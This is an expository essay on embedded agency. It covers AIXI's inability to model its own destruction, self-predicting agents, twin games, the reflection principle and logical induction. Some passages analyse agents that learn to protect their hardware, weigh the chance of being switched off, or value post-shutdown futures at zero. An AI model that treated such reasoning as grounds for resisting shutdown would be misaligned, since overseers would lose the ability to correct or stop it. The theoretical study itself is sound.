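Xia suggests that a human could press a punishment button whenever the robot gets near a cliff. Rob has three objections. The robot would learn to fear only what its trainers recognise as deadly. It might suspect a large reward at the bottom and risk a small punishment to find out. It would also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there.

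These objections show that training is unreliable, but not that AIXI is unable to represent the danger. The second claim is easier to assess when the damage stops short of destruction. Suppose a robot can get one point by picking up a magnet. It then chooses ten times between a green button worth one point and a red button worth nothing. The magnet scrambles its processor, so it presses buttons at random for all ten choices. It averages 1 + 5 = 6 points if it picks up the magnet and 10 if it doesn't. AIXI assumes that it will always choose well, so it expects 11 points with the magnet and picks it up.

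AIXI wouldn't learn from this mistake, and even after a hundred magnets it would still pick up the next one. Its record would show that pressing green always gave a point and pressing red never did, as its hypotheses predicted. The record would also show that the robot often pressed red, but AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and don't explain them.

Suppose instead that the magnet disturbed only the robot's arm, so that the robot chose green but the arm hit red. The record would show green going unrewarded, and AIXI would soon avoid magnets. So AIXI can learn about damage to its body but not to the process that makes its choices.

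### What it could learn from mirrors, damage and other agents

Several readers of the post thought that AIXI could learn enough to stay alive. One of them, Cyan, said that young children would also make fatal mistakes of this kind if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger agreed, and accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually learned one.

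Bensinger and Cyan disagreed about whether a program that stops printing can represent a world without AIXI. Bensinger argued that a program that halts predicts the end of everything, not a world without AIXI. Cyan answered that programs can model whole universes, including states in which the agent is absent. Cyan seems to be right. A program can simulate a laboratory, stop printing once the robot in it is destroyed, and go on simulating the people who clean up the pieces. The universal prior gives this program some weight, though probably less than a similar program that goes on printing blank input.

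The reader matheist imagined several robots in a room with cameras and mirrors. Each robot runs AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, and can plug into the others to read their observations and rewards. After some years, one robot might find that the simplest explanation of its own record is that it works like the others. If someone then drops an anvil on one robot and the rest read garbage from it, they might conclude that they should avoid anvils.

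Another reader, cromulented, objected that a twin's destruction doesn't end a robot's own input and is just another observation to it. This is true, but the robot doesn't need to experience the end of its own input to learn that crushed robots receive garbage and no reward.

The objection that a robot can't model its twin exactly is stronger. AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle, and running all of them takes about $t \times 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 20, AIXItl does about a million times as much work as any program it considers, so none of those programs could run a copy of AIXItl. It could still learn rough generalisations about its twins, and one about anvils might be enough.

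Another reader, itaibn0, gave the example of a single agent running on machines in several cities that share all their data. When someone destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. The agent could learn to protect its machines, and it would be natural for it to extrapolate to the loss of the last one. A reader called lmm asked why the agent should care about blank input from New York. It should care because losing that machine would leave it with fewer ways to get reward.

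This reply works for sensors and limbs. But the agent's memory and its ability to choose have survived every loss it has observed, and only the final loss would destroy them. Like the robot with the disturbed arm, the agent can learn about every kind of damage except this one. It might still avoid the final loss for the right practical reason, which is that it expects no reward afterwards.

### A world model with the agent in it

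Demski and Garrabrant describe a more general problem in *Embedded Agency*, which is that an agent smaller than its world can't hold an exact model of the world with itself in it. For example, a memory of 1,000 bits has $2^{1000}$ possible states, far too few to distinguish all the possible states of a million-bit world. A larger memory doesn't solve the problem, because the memory is also part of the world the model has to describe.

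Compression helps a little, because a short program can generate a very complicated world. In the discussion of Bensinger's post, cousin_it also pointed out that any sufficiently powerful language can express statements about itself. An agent might therefore store a program that exactly describes a world containing the agent, but it usually couldn't run the program fast enough to predict events before they happened.

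Even a very fast agent can't always predict its own action with certainty. Suppose it can go left or right, and it looks up the prediction and does the opposite. No definite prediction can be correct, so the agent needs to be able to assign probabilities to its own actions.

### When AIXI predicts its own actions

The most direct way to give AIXI such probabilities is to apply the universal prior to its whole history, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. They note that people usually assumed joint AIXI would fail but hadn't proved it.

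They consider a simple environment in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards so far falls towards zero, while the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns to it never falls below a positive constant. The proof uses Lattimore and colleagues' result that the universal prior can fail to learn that every second bit copies the one before.

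Normalisation helps here too. With normalised beliefs, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, as long as observations never end. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments with random elements.

The failure may never happen in practice, because joint AIXI might never choose a sequence that causes it, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and the bad sequence has to be uncomputable. But the best action in this environment is always to send a 1. If joint AIXI did that, its history would be an endless string of 1s, which the universal prior easily learns to predict.

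The analysis assumes an adversary because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Its prior therefore lacks a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives zero weight to the process that generates the history, so joint AIXI loses the usual guarantee that its predictions will converge to the truth.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restored the guarantee by giving the programs access to a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about the probabilities of programs' outputs, including those of programs that consult the same oracle. If a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to go left than right, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts, the oracle can answer at random. The program then goes each way with probability 1/2, which is consistent with either answer.

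The claims about AIXI and destruction therefore have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses | Proved |
| AIXI can't learn that something disturbs its choosing | Follows from its definition, since it doesn't treat its actions as evidence |
| Joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment | Proved for some sequences of actions |
| Joint AIXI would choose such a sequence | Open |
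| A robot based on AIXI would destroy itself | Argued, and disputed |

Wyeth and Hutter don't deal with the agent's destruction in their theorems. They describe a more radical approach by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. This approach seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They leave some other departures from AIXI, including infra-Bayesian physicalism, outside the scope of their paper.

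### Universes instead of environments

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a fuller theory of agents that predict both their actions and their observations. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which assigns probabilities to whole histories. One part of a universe describes how the agent will act, and the other describes what it will observe as a result. The universe may also contain other agents that are predicting this one.

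The agent's beliefs are a Bayesian mixture $\rho$ of universes, in which each universe $\lambda$ has a weight $w(\lambda)$. From this mixture the agent gets a *self-model*, $\rho(a \mid h)$, which is the probability that it will take action $a$ next if its history so far is $h$. It also gets an *environment model*, $\rho(e \mid ha)$, which is the probability of receiving the observation and reward $e$ if it takes that action. The agent updates its weights twice in each cycle, once on what it does and once on what it then receives:

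$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)} \qquad\qquad w(\lambda \mid hae) = w(\lambda \mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid ha)}{\rho(e \mid ha)}$$

Unlike AIXI, an embedded agent updates on its own actions. If it kept pressing red after picking up magnets, it would shift its weights towards universes in which magnets make it press at random.

To choose, the agent considers each action as if it had just learned that it was taking it. It takes the action with the highest value of

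$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid ha)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r(e) + \gamma\,V(hae)\big]$$

Here $r(e)$ is the reward, $V$ is the value of what follows, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. This is a form of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action would cause, so it uses the same weights for every action.

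An agent can calculate $V$ in two main ways. An agent that uses the *embedded best response* assumes it will choose optimally at every later step. A *one-step planner* optimises only its next action and uses its self-model to predict its later actions.

### A robot that doesn't know which way it will go

Suppose a robot can reach its charger by a path or along a ledge. The path always gives it 0.7 of a full charge. The ledge gives it a full charge if it gets across and nothing if it falls into the net below. The robot considers two universes, which differ in what kind of robot it is:

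| | Sure-footed | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before acting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it takes the ledge | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it gets across if it does | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Weight after it takes the ledge | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Before acting, the robot gives itself a 50% chance of taking the ledge. Taking the ledge would be evidence that it is sure-footed, so it estimates its chance of getting across that way as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. This is better than the path's 0.7, so the robot takes the ledge. A causal reasoner would leave the probability of being sure-footed at 0.5, estimate the chance of crossing the ledge at 0.6 and take the path.

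The robot's reasoning is wishful thinking in this case. Clumsy and sure-footed robots apply the same rule and choose the ledge, so choosing it is no evidence that a robot is sure-footed. If an engineer built 1,000 of these robots, half of them clumsy, about 600 would get across, for an average of 0.6 of a charge per robot.

The robot goes wrong because neither universe includes the rule it actually follows. We can try to correct this by adding two universes, one for each kind of robot, in which it always takes the ledge. If all four universes start out equally likely, the probability of getting across given that it takes the ledge falls to 0.66. The robot now prefers the path, so the two new universes also misdescribe what it does.

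Adding two more universes, in which the robot always takes the path, solves the problem. They don't change the figure of 0.66, because they rule out taking the ledge. The robot takes the path, and one of its six universes now describes it correctly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a similar loop between two agents that model each other, in which adding one agent's policy to the other's hypotheses can change both policies.

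If the mixture has a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of its actions and observations converge, with probability 1, to those of the true universe. A grain of truth is much harder to arrange for all computable universes than for six. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gets one using reflective oracles, and also using a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can use the predictor itself.

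### Playing against a copy

Treating one's own action as evidence is easier to defend when another agent runs the same algorithm. In the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gains a point whatever the other does, so under standard game theory each agent should defect. But exact copies will make the same choice, so an agent that knows it faces a copy can expect 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

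The agents don't need to know at the start that they are copies. In one example in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each agent gives probability $\alpha$ to the other being an identical copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. The agents play repeatedly, care only about the current round and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move. With these payoffs, each cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that the other is a copy.

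Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2. Let a tenth of the prior over policies go to "always defect", and the rest to policies that defect for some number of rounds and then cooperate for ever, with each extra round halving the weight. (Other policies need a tiny weight too, so that no history is impossible.) The agents' beliefs then change as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an independent agent would have defected every time | Belief that the other is a copy | Next move |
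|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 31% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 43% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 54% | Cooperate |

They cooperate from the fourth round on. If $\alpha$ were 1/11 or less, they would defect forever, because the belief could never rise above 50%. The outcome therefore depends on the prior, even though the agents are identical in both cases. A preference for short programs supports a large $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

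In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Under the general theorem, agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if they play a repeated game, observe one another's moves and have a grain of truth. If they also start with the same mixture, their behaviour approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, where each agent's choice is also optimal given the real similarities between them. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, but it is never a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own move.

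These results depend on the agent's beliefs about itself being linked to its beliefs about the rest of the world. If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, an embedded agent behaves like an ordinary one. A universal prior over universes always links them, because universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions.

Cooperation doesn't prove that an agent reasons in this way, though. An ordinary agent that gives probability $\alpha$ to an environment that copies whatever it does would also learn to cooperate, because it would come to believe that its cooperation *causes* the other agent's. That belief is false, but no move in the game will reveal the mistake.

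### Actions the agent expects never to take

An agent that has become certain it will cooperate still has to work out what would happen if it defected. Bayes' theorem gives no answer for an action with probability zero, because the calculation would divide by zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore requires a *grain of uncertainty*, a positive probability for every possible history. Including one universe that behaves completely at random is enough to meet this requirement.

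But a tiny probability can come from very unrepresentative hypotheses. Suppose the robot with six universes takes the path every day. The table compares its chance of getting across if it chose the ledge with its chance if somebody simply put it there:

| Days on the path | If it chose the ledge | If somebody put it there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 3 | 34% | 54% |
| 10 | 30% | 58% |

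The robot has learned nothing about the ledge itself. The first day on the path rules out the two universes in which it always takes the ledge. The two in which it always takes the path contribute nothing to the forecast of what happens if it takes the ledge. That forecast therefore depends entirely on the two original universes, even though they hold only 5% of the total weight after ten days. If either of them is right, taking the path so often suggests that the robot is clumsy.

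In the limit, the probability of an action can fall to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* then defines the missing forecasts by a *conditional completion*. One takes a series of beliefs that give the action smaller and smaller probabilities, and sees what they predict for it as the probability approaches zero. The result depends on which series one picks. Suppose an agent's probability for mutual cooperation approaches 1:

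| Where the remaining probability goes | Expected reply to defecting | Points from defecting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | Defection | 1 | Cooperate |
| Only this agent defects | Cooperation | 3 | Defect |

Both series end with certainty that both agents will cooperate. An agent that acts on the first series will cooperate for ever and never find out what would have happened if it had defected. A critic of its belief has to appeal to something other than its record, such as the design of the two agents. The definition of an embedded equilibrium allows for this by taking the completion from outside the agent. For example, a researcher may have set up an experiment in which all the agents must use the same policy.

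The problem gets worse when agents must also learn what rewards they will get. Any set of deterministic policies, however bad, can be optimal for the agents following them, given beliefs that their observations never contradict. For instance, an agent may believe that any change to its routine would be catastrophic, so it never makes one and never learns otherwise.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs. It mentions Thompson sampling as one method, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. This could help the robot learn about the ledge, because there is a net. The method would be dangerous at a cliff without a net, where an agent that gave 1% weight to the hypothesis that a large reward lies at the bottom would have about a 1% chance of jumping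 on each draw.

### From damage to destruction

Self-prediction improves on AIXI in the magnet example, but only if the agent uses its self-model when it plans. Suppose an embedded agent has learned that magnets make it press buttons at random. If later rewards aren't discounted, a one-step planner that predicts its ten later choices from the self-model expects 6 points with the magnet and 10 without it, so it leaves the magnet alone. An agent that uses the embedded best response replaces the self-model with the best possible policy, so it expects 11 points with the magnet and picks it up, as AIXI would.

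Looking further ahead can therefore make the mistake worse. An agent that optimises its next five choices, counting the magnet as the first, expects 8 points from picking it up. One that optimises its next ten expects 10.5, so it picks the magnet up. The theorem that, under certain conditions, planners come to behave as if they optimised their whole future, however many steps they look ahead, does not apply here. It assumes that the agent always acts by the same planning rule, and the magnet stops it from doing so.

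Termination fits the framework less well. Its definition of a universe gives probabilities to infinite histories, so there is always another action and another observation. A crushed robot can be described as a machine that does nothing and receives blank input forever. This improves on AIXI because the universe can predict that the robot stops acting. But the observations never end, and each blank one still needs a reward.

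The paper introduces semimeasures, which allow a history to end, as background. But its rules for choosing and its results about equilibria use universes that never end, and none of those results concerns an agent's destruction. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes adding a "death" symbol to the 0s and 1s that programs can print. One could also add such a symbol to a universe's observations. An agent that is still running would have no record of the symbol, so it would have to learn when to expect it in some other way.

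An embedded agent could learn about its own destruction from other agents. Rob complains that he can see people die and draw conclusions about a class that includes himself, whereas AIXI has no reason to think that it belongs to any such class. An embedded agent can have such a reason. If it has watched a hundred robots of its own design stop moving when anvils fell on them, a universe in which anvils stop every robot of that design is simpler than one in which the agent is an exception. This argument goes beyond what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves about agents in games, but it uses the same principle that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations.

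## Relying on the beliefs of a future self that may not exist

An agent that can predict its own actions can also predict its future beliefs and sometimes learn from them. Suppose a woman will read a reliable weather forecast tomorrow. If she knew today that the forecast would leave her 80% confident of rain on Saturday, she might as well be 80% confident already. But how should she use such a prediction if she may not live until tomorrow?

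### The reflection principle

In his 1984 article *Belief and the Will*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into a general rule, the *reflection principle*:

$$P(A \mid p_t(A) = x) = x$$

Here $P$ is a person's credence today and $p_t$ is her credence at a later time $t$. Given that she will have credence $x$ in $A$ later, she should have credence $x$ in it now. If she is sure to have some definite credence later but doesn't know which, it follows that today's credence should be the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

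$$P(A) = \sum_x x\,P(p_t(A) = x)$$

If she has an even chance of ending up at 0.8 or 0.2, she should be at 0.5 today.

The original argument for the principle is that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who violates it. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the bets in general form. For example, suppose the woman thinks there is an even chance that her credence in rain will be 0.8 tomorrow, but thinks that rain would be only 60% likely in that case. A bookmaker who knows this can do the following:

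1. Today he buys a ticket from her for 60 cents. It pays a dollar if it rains, but he gets his money back if her credence tomorrow isn't 0.8.
2. He also bets her 10 cents, at even odds, that her credence tomorrow won't be 0.8.
3. If it is 0.8, he sells the ticket back to her tomorrow for 80 cents.

She considers each deal fair when he offers it. If her credence tomorrow is 0.8, he makes 20 cents on the ticket and loses 10 on the side bet. Otherwise he just wins 10 cents on the side bet. Either way, she loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

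In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen no longer wants to rely on bets. He imagines a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain, even though his own manual implies that whatever data come in overnight will bring the figure below 20% by morning. The forecaster's procedures are flawed even if nobody bets on them. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. Agents that update by Bayes' theorem satisfy this version automatically, as long as they are sure to be around to update, because their credence today is an average of what it would be after each possible piece of evidence.

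### Drugs, forgetting and self-doubt

According to Briggs's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, which collects six kinds of counterexample to the reflection principle, most philosophers find the principle implausible. In one counterexample, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure she will take LSQ tonight shouldn't now be 99% confident that she can fly. In another, from William Talbott, a woman is eating spaghetti and expects to forget it. Later she will know only that she has spaghetti for one dinner in ten, so her credence that she had it tonight will be 10%. Her credence should be far higher now, while she is looking at her plate.

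A bookmaker could still exploit both people. The future drug-taker would sell him a ticket for one cent that pays a dollar if she can fly, then buy it back tomorrow for 98 cents. Christensen concludes that such losses show that a person's beliefs on two days conflict, not that she is irrational. He thinks this conflict is no worse than two people disagreeing. Briggs replies that people need to agree more with their later selves than with strangers to reason and make plans.

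Van Fraassen defends the principle by restricting what counts as a later belief. He argues that what someone says under the influence of a powerful drug doesn't express her opinion. If she will still be able to manage her opinions, she should commit herself to changing them only for good reasons. He also says that a sensible person who forgets her meals would later have no definite opinion about what she ate on any particular day. But he admits there are borderline cases, such as a guest who is confident after several drinks that he can drive home.

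Briggs instead changes the principle. Her *Qualified Reflection* applies only to a person who is certain that she will update by Bayes' theorem and that her evidence will be true. Few people are certain of this, so she adds a version with a correction:

$$P(A \mid p_t(A) = x) = x - D_x$$

The correction $D_x$ is how far the person expects $x$ to exceed the credence her later evidence would support. Suppose a persuasive magician will tell you how a fair coin landed, and you will believe him completely. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If he reports heads, he is right with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. So $D_1$ is 0.05, and your current credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95.

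This formula follows from the rules of probability alone, but it helps only people who have some idea how their later judgment will fail. Briggs thinks the bookmaker's sure profit shows *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one will reason badly, rather than incoherence. Self-doubt is often reasonable. She distinguishes self-doubt from incoherence by asking whether the same bets would also lose if the person's beliefs were different. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that this test sets the standard for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

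### The coin that destroys the agent on tails

The drug and the forgotten spaghetti both leave a later self with poor beliefs, but relying on a later self's beliefs can also be a problem when that self reasons perfectly. Suppose an agent knows that somebody will toss a fair coin tonight and destroy the agent if it lands tails. If the agent exists tomorrow, it will be certain that the coin landed heads, and it will be right. Its credence in heads today should still be 1/2.

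The three versions of the principle give different results here, although they agree for an agent that is sure to survive:

| Version | What it requires today | Does a credence of 1/2 satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Credence 1 in heads, *given* that a later self will be certain of heads | Yes |
| Average | Credence 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 in heads and 1/2 × 0 = 0 in tails | For heads, but not for tails |
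| Range | Credence 1 in heads, the only opinion a later self could have | No |

Van Fraassen's original formula is the conditional one, and it still holds here because a later self is certain of heads only if the coin lands heads. He derived the average only for people who are sure to have a credence later. If the agent uses the average anyway, its credences in heads and tails add up to only 1/2. The other half is the probability that there will be no later self, like the missing probability in a semimeasure.

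The range version fails outright. Van Fraassen says the principle doesn't apply to a time when a person is sure she will be dead, but this agent isn't sure it will be gone. He adds in a note that people seldom rule out a complete mental breakdown, and that he wouldn't count anything he said during one as his opinion. If the agent likewise excludes futures in which it has no later self, the only opinion left in the range is certainty of heads.

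His forecaster example can show why this isn't a fault in the agent. Suppose the studio floods whenever it rains overnight, so that no morning bulletin goes out. Every morning bulletin that airs will then give a lower chance of rain than the evening one did. The evening forecasts can still be well calibrated, with rain on about half of the nights given a 50% chance.

To repair the average version, the agent has to add the futures in which it has no later self. Let $S$ be the claim that it survives until $t$, and suppose that a surviving self will update correctly. Then, by the rule of total probability,

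$$P(A) = P(S)\,E[p_t(A) \mid S] + P(\neg S)\,P(A \mid \neg S)$$

For heads this gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, and for tails it gives 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The agent can't get the last factor, $P(A \mid \neg S)$, from any later belief, so it has to work that factor out today from what it knows about the setup.

If the agent leaves out the second term, it has 1/2 for heads and 0 for tails. To make these add up to 1, it must divide them by $P(S)$, which gives $P(A \mid S)$, its credence given that it survives. Like normalising a semimeasure, this gives what the agent will believe tomorrow if it survives, not what it should believe today.

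Most cases are less extreme than the coin. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 30% chance that her tumour is malignant. Surgery will kill her with probability 0.5 if it is malignant and 0.1 if it isn't:

| | Probability | Chance that the tumour is malignant |
|---|---|---|
| She survives | 0.78 | 19% |
| She dies | 0.22 | 68% |
| Average over both | 1 | 30% |

If she wakes up from surgery, she should be 19% confident that the tumour is malignant until a laboratory result comes back. She knows this before the surgery. But if she adopted 19% today, she would estimate her risk of dying in surgery as 18% instead of 22%.

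The size of the error depends on how much survival has to do with the question:

$$P(A \mid S) - P(A) = P(\neg S)\,\big[P(A \mid S) - P(A \mid \neg S)\big]$$

If the surgery had nothing to do with Saturday's weather, the patient could defer to her surviving self about the weather without correction. Even when a correction is needed, the error from leaving it out is never larger than the chance of not surviving. Someone with a 1% risk of dying before tomorrow can therefore ignore that risk when she relies on tomorrow's beliefs, unless an error of one percentage point matters to her.

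### Could a bookmaker profit from the omission?

The bookmaker can't guarantee a loss for the agent with a credence of 1/2. The agent would sell him a ticket on heads for 50 cents today. If the coin landed heads, the agent would buy the ticket back for a dollar tomorrow, losing 50 cents. If the coin landed tails, the agent would no longer exist to buy the ticket back, and its estate would keep the 50 cents, so the odds are fair. Briggs lists several conditions for a sure loss, including that the agent still has a well-defined credence at the later time. Destruction violates that condition.

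An agent that leaves out its own destruction is certain of heads, so it would pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. It gains a cent on heads and loses 99 cents on tails, an average loss of 49 cents. A bookmaker who sold such tickets to 1,000 of these agents, each with its own coin, would take in $990 and pay out about $500. The roughly 500 survivors would each be a cent richer, and none would have a record of a loss.

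So the bookmaker makes a large profit on average, but no set of bets would guarantee him a profit from any one agent. The agent is badly wrong about a fair coin, but its credences are coherent because they are those of an ordinary probability distribution conditioned on survival. If it sticks to them and updates by Bayes' theorem, nothing it believes tomorrow will conflict with what it believes today.

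He can make a sure profit if the agent applies the rule only some of the time. Suppose the toss is on Wednesday. On Monday the agent considers every future and sells a ticket on heads for 50 cents. On Tuesday it considers only the futures it will live to see, so it buys the ticket back for 99 cents. It has lost 49 cents before anyone tosses the coin.

Van Fraassen's original argument therefore can't refute consistent agents of this kind. A better objection is that onlookers who record all 1,000 tosses will find heads in about half of them. The agent could reply that it doesn't care about money it loses only when it is dead. That might justify its bets, but not its certainty that the coin will land heads.

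### Logical induction

So far, the uncertainty about later beliefs has come from evidence that hasn't arrived. A reasoner can also be unsure what it will conclude from evidence it already has, because it hasn't finished thinking. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes every agent already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. In the mid-2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed a theory for reasoners without this knowledge. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents the theory in full, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a short account.

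The theory treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence $\phi$ is worth a dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's probability for $\phi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is 0.5, anyone can buy shares in $\phi$ from it or sell shares to it for 50 cents each that day. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

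This rules out many kinds of persistent error. For example, if the reasoner kept selling shares in provable sentences for 60 cents, a trader with a simple strategy could buy them and collect a dollar each time a proof was found. *Logical Induction* also describes an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any one trader, there are prices at which that trader won't trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader won't trade.

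Since the reasoner is an algorithm, a claim about its later prices is a mathematical sentence and has a price today. One example is "On day 1,000, the price of $\phi$ will be above 70 cents." The theory uses the prices of such sentences to represent the reasoner's uncertainty about its later beliefs.

### Expected future beliefs and self-trust

Two of the theorems in *Logical Induction* closely resemble the reflection principle. Let $f(n)$ be a day later than $n$, chosen by a rule that isn't too hard to compute, and let $\mathbb{E}_n$ be the reasoner's expected value on day $n$. For any series of quantities $X_n$ between 0 and 1 that a fast algorithm can write down,

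$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}[X_n]\big] - \mathbb{E}_n[X_n] \to 0$$

as $n$ grows. The reasoner's present expectation of a quantity approaches its expectation of what it will expect later. For sentences, this means that today's probability approaches the average later probability, as in the second formula of this section.

The *self-trust* theorem corresponds to van Fraassen's conditional formula:

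$$\mathbb{E}_n[\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)\, I_n] \gtrsim p_n\,\mathbb{E}_n[I_n]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)$ is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise, and $I_n$ indicates whether the later price $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$ is above $p_n$. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. So, conditional on later giving $\phi_n$ a probability above 0.8, the reasoner now gives $\phi_n$ a probability of at least about 0.8. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) summarises this as logical inductors learning to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones.

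The indicator $I_n$ has to be slightly blurred, rising gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes $p_n$. With a sharp cut-off, self-trust would fail for sentences about their own prices, such as "my price on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so supposing a price that high should lower the reasoner's probability for it to zero. MIRI explains that logical inductors price sentences like this extremely close to 50 cents, and no fast method can tell whether a given price is just above or just below. With a blurred cut-off, such tiny differences have little effect. Van Fraassen had also noticed that paradoxes threaten the reflection principle if it applies to every sentence.

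Both theorems describe what happens in the limit, so they don't give a day by which the reasoner's expectations will agree to within, say, 1%. The self-trust theorem also guarantees very little about later prices that the reasoner considers increasingly improbable, because both sides of the inequality then shrink to zero. Neither theorem covers anything like LSQ, because the prices on day $f(n)$ come from the same undamaged algorithm as today's and can't represent a machine whose processor a magnet has scrambled.

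Part of the interest in self-trust comes from research on whether agents keep their properties over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that early work had agents prove that their actions would meet some standard, but Löb's theorem was an obstacle because it limits how far a logical system can prove that its own proofs are sound. The paper sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility instead.

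### A reasoner that might stop

A logical inductor is an infinite sequence of daily prices, so in that sense the theory assumes that the reasoner never stops. It assumes nothing about any machine, however, because a calculation determines the price of $\phi$ on day 1,000 whether or not anyone carries it out, just as one determines each digit of √7.

Critch's slides *Logical Induction* include a result that is easy to mistake for a forecast of survival. Let $\text{con}(t)$ be the sentence that no proof of $t$ or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from the reasoner's axioms. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows,

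$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\text{con}(f(n))) = 1$$

The reasoner comes to trust its axioms even for proofs far too long for any real machine to check, and this doesn't require it to trust the hardware.

The difference matters when survival depends on the answer to a question. Suppose a machine that runs a logical inductor assigns probability 1/2 to the claim that the billionth digit of √7 is even. An engineer will calculate the digit and scrap the machine if the digit is odd. If the machine survives, it can conclude that the digit is even, just as the man who guessed a digit of pi could learn from waking up. But the *algorithm's* price on a late enough day is close to 1 if the digit is even and close to 0 if it is odd, and today's expectation of that price is about 1/2.

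So the machine can still trust its later self about mathematics, if "later self" means whatever the algorithm would eventually output. The theory then supplies the second term of the repair by itself. The average includes the price close to 0, even though the machine will never reach the day that price belongs to.

This works less neatly for the coin, because no calculation determines how it lands. The agent could ask what it would believe tomorrow if it were spared on tails and shown the coin. It would then be certain of tails, which gives the right average. If it were spared without being shown the coin, it would wrongly conclude from being alive that the coin had landed heads.

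A reasoner that relies on its later self to *do* something also has to allow for the chance that that self won't exist. Suppose it could answer a question today with a 70% chance of being right, or think for another week and raise that to 95%. If there is a 30% chance that somebody will switch it off during the week, waiting gives it only a 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%, chance of answering correctly. Self-trust can justify relying on the 95%, but the reasoner needs another way to estimate the chance of being switched off.

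## What an unobserved future is worth in a decision

Even if the reasoner in the last example knows the chance that somebody will switch it off, it can't decide whether to go on thinking until it has some measure of how bad that would be. An agent that maximises a sum of rewards already has such a measure, whether or not its designer thought about the question. Rewards that never arrive add nothing to the sum, so the agent values the future after it is switched off at zero.

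### An ending counts as zero

Martin and colleagues prove this for any environment $\mu$ with missing probability. They construct a second environment $\mu'$ that never ends. Wherever $\mu$ would have stopped, $\mu'$ sends a special "death" observation with a reward of zero, and it keeps sending it for ever, whatever the agent does. Every policy $\pi$ then has the same value in both:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu'} = V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

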